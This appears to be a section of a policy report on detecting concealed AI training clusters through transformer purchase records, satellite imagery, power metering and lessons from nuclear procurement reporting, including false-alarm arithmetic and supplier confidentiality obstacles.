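### Four hundred false alarms

Even with complete records, the monitor would have trouble picking out orders for hidden clusters, because they are rare and bulk orders are common. Suppose makers receive 20,000 bulk orders in a year, 20 of them for hidden clusters. Suppose also that a screening rule based on quantity, customer and address catches 90% of the orders for hidden clusters and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These figures are all invented.

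The rule flags 18 of the 20 concealed clusters and 2% of the other 19,980 orders, which is about 400. Only 18 of the roughly 418 flags, or 4.3%, are correct, even though the rule sounds accurate.

Before screening, the odds that an order is for a concealed cluster are 20 to 19,980, or 1 to 999. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of concealed-cluster orders that are flagged divided by the share of other orders that are flagged, or 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45. The odds become 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22. A flagged order is therefore 43 times as likely as an average order to be for a concealed cluster, but it is still probably for something else.

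The monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct. This seems unachievable for transformers, because American makers could not name any physical feature that sets data-center units apart. It would help to keep a list of declared data centers and their addresses. The monitor could then check whether each site is getting more equipment than it should and screen only the remaining orders.

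When supplier records are incomplete, the ratio of correct to false flags depends on which makers the concealed buyers choose. If the records cover 35% of orders and buyers choose makers without regard to whether they report, the monitor would expect about 6 correct flags and 140 false ones. If all 20 concealed buyers choose makers that do not report, it would get the same 140 false flags and no correct ones. The monitor could not easily distinguish these two situations using the records alone.

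### Checking a lead against a second source

Having 96% of flags turn out to be false is less of a problem if the next check is cheap, such as buying a commercial satellite image. It would be unacceptable if every flag led to an inspection in another country. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of these images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $500 per square kilometer, images covering one square kilometer at each of the 418 flagged sites would cost $209,000. Minimum order sizes and analysts' time would add to this, but the total would still be far less than the cost of a few dozen inspections.

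Suppose image analysts recognize 80% of the concealed clusters and mistake 5% of the other sites for clusters. If the monitor keeps only the orders that both methods flag, about 14 of the 18 clusters remain, along with 20 of the 400 false alarms, so 42% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the monitor then misses about 6 of the original 20 clusters instead of 2.

The monitor could instead investigate any site that either method flags. It would need images for all 20,000 orders and would find nearly every cluster, but it would also have almost 1,400 false alarms.

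| Rule | Concealed clusters flagged (of 20) | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier records alone | 18 | 400 | 4% |
| Both methods agree, with independent errors | 14 | 20 | 42% |
| Both methods agree, with related errors | 14 | 160 | 8% |
| Either method is enough | about 20 | 1,380 | 1% |

A good second source makes different mistakes from the supplier records. The row for related errors covers the case where the mistakes overlap, and analysts wrongly confirm 40% of the supplier screen's false alarms instead of 5%. This could easily happen because an ordinary data center buys the same transformers as an AI cluster and also has rows of chillers, so both methods would flag it. Images would immediately rule out a solar farm, which buys many transformers but has no chillers.

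Power records would share some of the errors in supplier records. Both could confuse a cryptocurrency mine with a data center, because a mine also buys transformers in bulk and has the same flat load. More detailed power measurements might distinguish the two. In AI training, the chips typically work through a step together, using a lot of power, and then exchange results, using less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that this cycle repeats about once a second and that a power meter outside the operator's control can detect it. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a probe on a chip's own power cable distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy.

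Monitoring is harder with a meter for a whole site, because the meter samples only about ten times a second, roughly a million times more slowly than the 10-megahertz probe, and the equipment between it and the chips smooths the signal. Ten samples a second is still enough to capture a one-second cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* concludes that hiding from such a meter is expensive, but this applies to synchronous training, in which all the chips keep in step. A site that only runs finished models might not show the cycle. Somebody also has to attach the meter to the site's supply cable, so the method is useful only after a supplier record or some other lead has identified the site.

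Colossus shows what independent sources can add. The Memphis utility had marked two substations on a map, one of them planned for 150 MW. Satellite images then showed a third of about the same size, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement that the site would receive a second 150 MW. Aerial photographs from April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines at the site, though xAI had permits for only 15. Relying on the permits would have undercounted the turbines, and the photographs revealed a discrepancy only when compared with the permits.

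### Procurement enquiries in the nuclear field

The IAEA has used suppliers' information for two decades. Libya admitted in 2003 that it had tried to build nuclear weapons with equipment from a smuggling network, and in 2004 the agency set up a unit to analyze nuclear trade. The agency's member states failed to agree on the wider reporting scheme described earlier, so it had to rely on governments that chose to help.

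In a conference abstract, Marinova (2014), an IAEA analyst, wrote that several member states voluntarily give the agency full details of enquiries that reach expert suppliers of nuclear-related goods. The IAEA's analysts use the enquiries to work out what a country can make or import, and compare the result with what it has declared. Even if a company refuses to sell, the enquiry can provide a lead because it shows what somebody wanted to buy.

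When the analysts find a transaction that doesn't fit, the IAEA follows up with the country concerned and can send it questions within the limits of that country's safeguards agreement. Trade data helps the agency decide what to investigate, but does not by itself establish a violation.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the enquiries work. Marinova calls trade information a valuable independent input, but she works for the IAEA, which keeps most safeguards information confidential. In the clearest public example in this literature, Syria's barite purchases helped inspectors assess a site they already suspected.

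When reporting is voluntary, a lack of reports is also hard to interpret. A United Nations panel monitoring sanctions on Iran noticed that governments were reporting far fewer illicit purchases for Iran's nuclear program. Iran Watch's *U.N. Panel Reports “Drastic” Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement* quotes two possible explanations from the panel, that Iran might have been buying less or that some governments might have stopped reporting to avoid upsetting negotiations. An AI monitor that received no reports from a country's transformer makers would face the same uncertainty, particularly if that country's government was negotiating with the monitor's own government.

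Nuclear suppliers can also spot and report suspicious enquiries more easily than transformer makers could. Some of their products have few legitimate buyers, so an unusual enquiry stands out. Export controls already require them to check their customers, and by 2009 the IAEA Bulletin was describing companies with compliance programs for this purpose. A firm that sells 3 MVA transformers to hospitals and car plants has much less reason to ask what a customer does, and its sales staff would have to learn which enquiries to report.

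### Why electrical suppliers might refuse

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether verification is technically possible, and they warn that legal and commercial obstacles could stop it before technical limits do. For electrical suppliers, the most immediate obstacle is the contract, since data-center owners commonly require suppliers to keep project details secret and enforce that requirement. In July 2025, xAI sued a former subcontractor's technician for allegedly photographing the inside of Colossus and sharing the pictures online, and asked the court for a restraining order and the seizure of his devices. A manufacturer that voluntarily gave a monitor a site's electrical diagram could expect a similar response.

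Order books are also commercially sensitive. They show prices and, because operators reserve equipment so early, can show where a technology company plans to expand before it has bought the land. LS Electric, for example, announces its American contracts without naming the client. Manufacturers would worry about competitors seeing the data, and competition law often bars rivals from sharing prices and customer lists, so each firm would have to report separately to an authority that kept the information confidential.

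If reporting is voluntary and customers value secrecy, even for ordinary business reasons, they will prefer a maker that does not report. Reporting firms would lose sales, which would also reduce the monitor's coverage. A legal duty on every maker and importer removes this disadvantage within one country and usually overrides a confidentiality clause, but it can't do the same abroad. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without the government's approval.

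Banks are a precedent for such a duty. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they think a transaction may involve a crime. The law protects them from being sued for reporting and forbids them to tell the customer. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, a report helped uncover an international bribery scheme, leading to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. They suggest that banks could also flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. Banks might notice transformer purchases too, through advance payments. Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that buyers of on-site power systems now routinely pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue.

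But banks file millions of these reports a year, partly because they can be penalized for failing to report but not for reporting too much. Transformer makers under the same rule would probably do the same, and the monitor would have even more false alarms to check.

A fixed threshold would be simpler for suppliers because they would not have to judge anyone's motives. They could, for instance, have to report any customer who orders more than 50 MVA of distribution transformers in a year. That would catch the 132 MVA for a 100 MW site if one maker supplied it all. But buyers can stay below a threshold, and the UN panel found that Iran's networks looked for goods just under export control limits. The authority would therefore have to add up orders from different makers by delivery address. It would also need reports from integrators and distributors, whose records are often the only ones that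 connect a transformer to a site.
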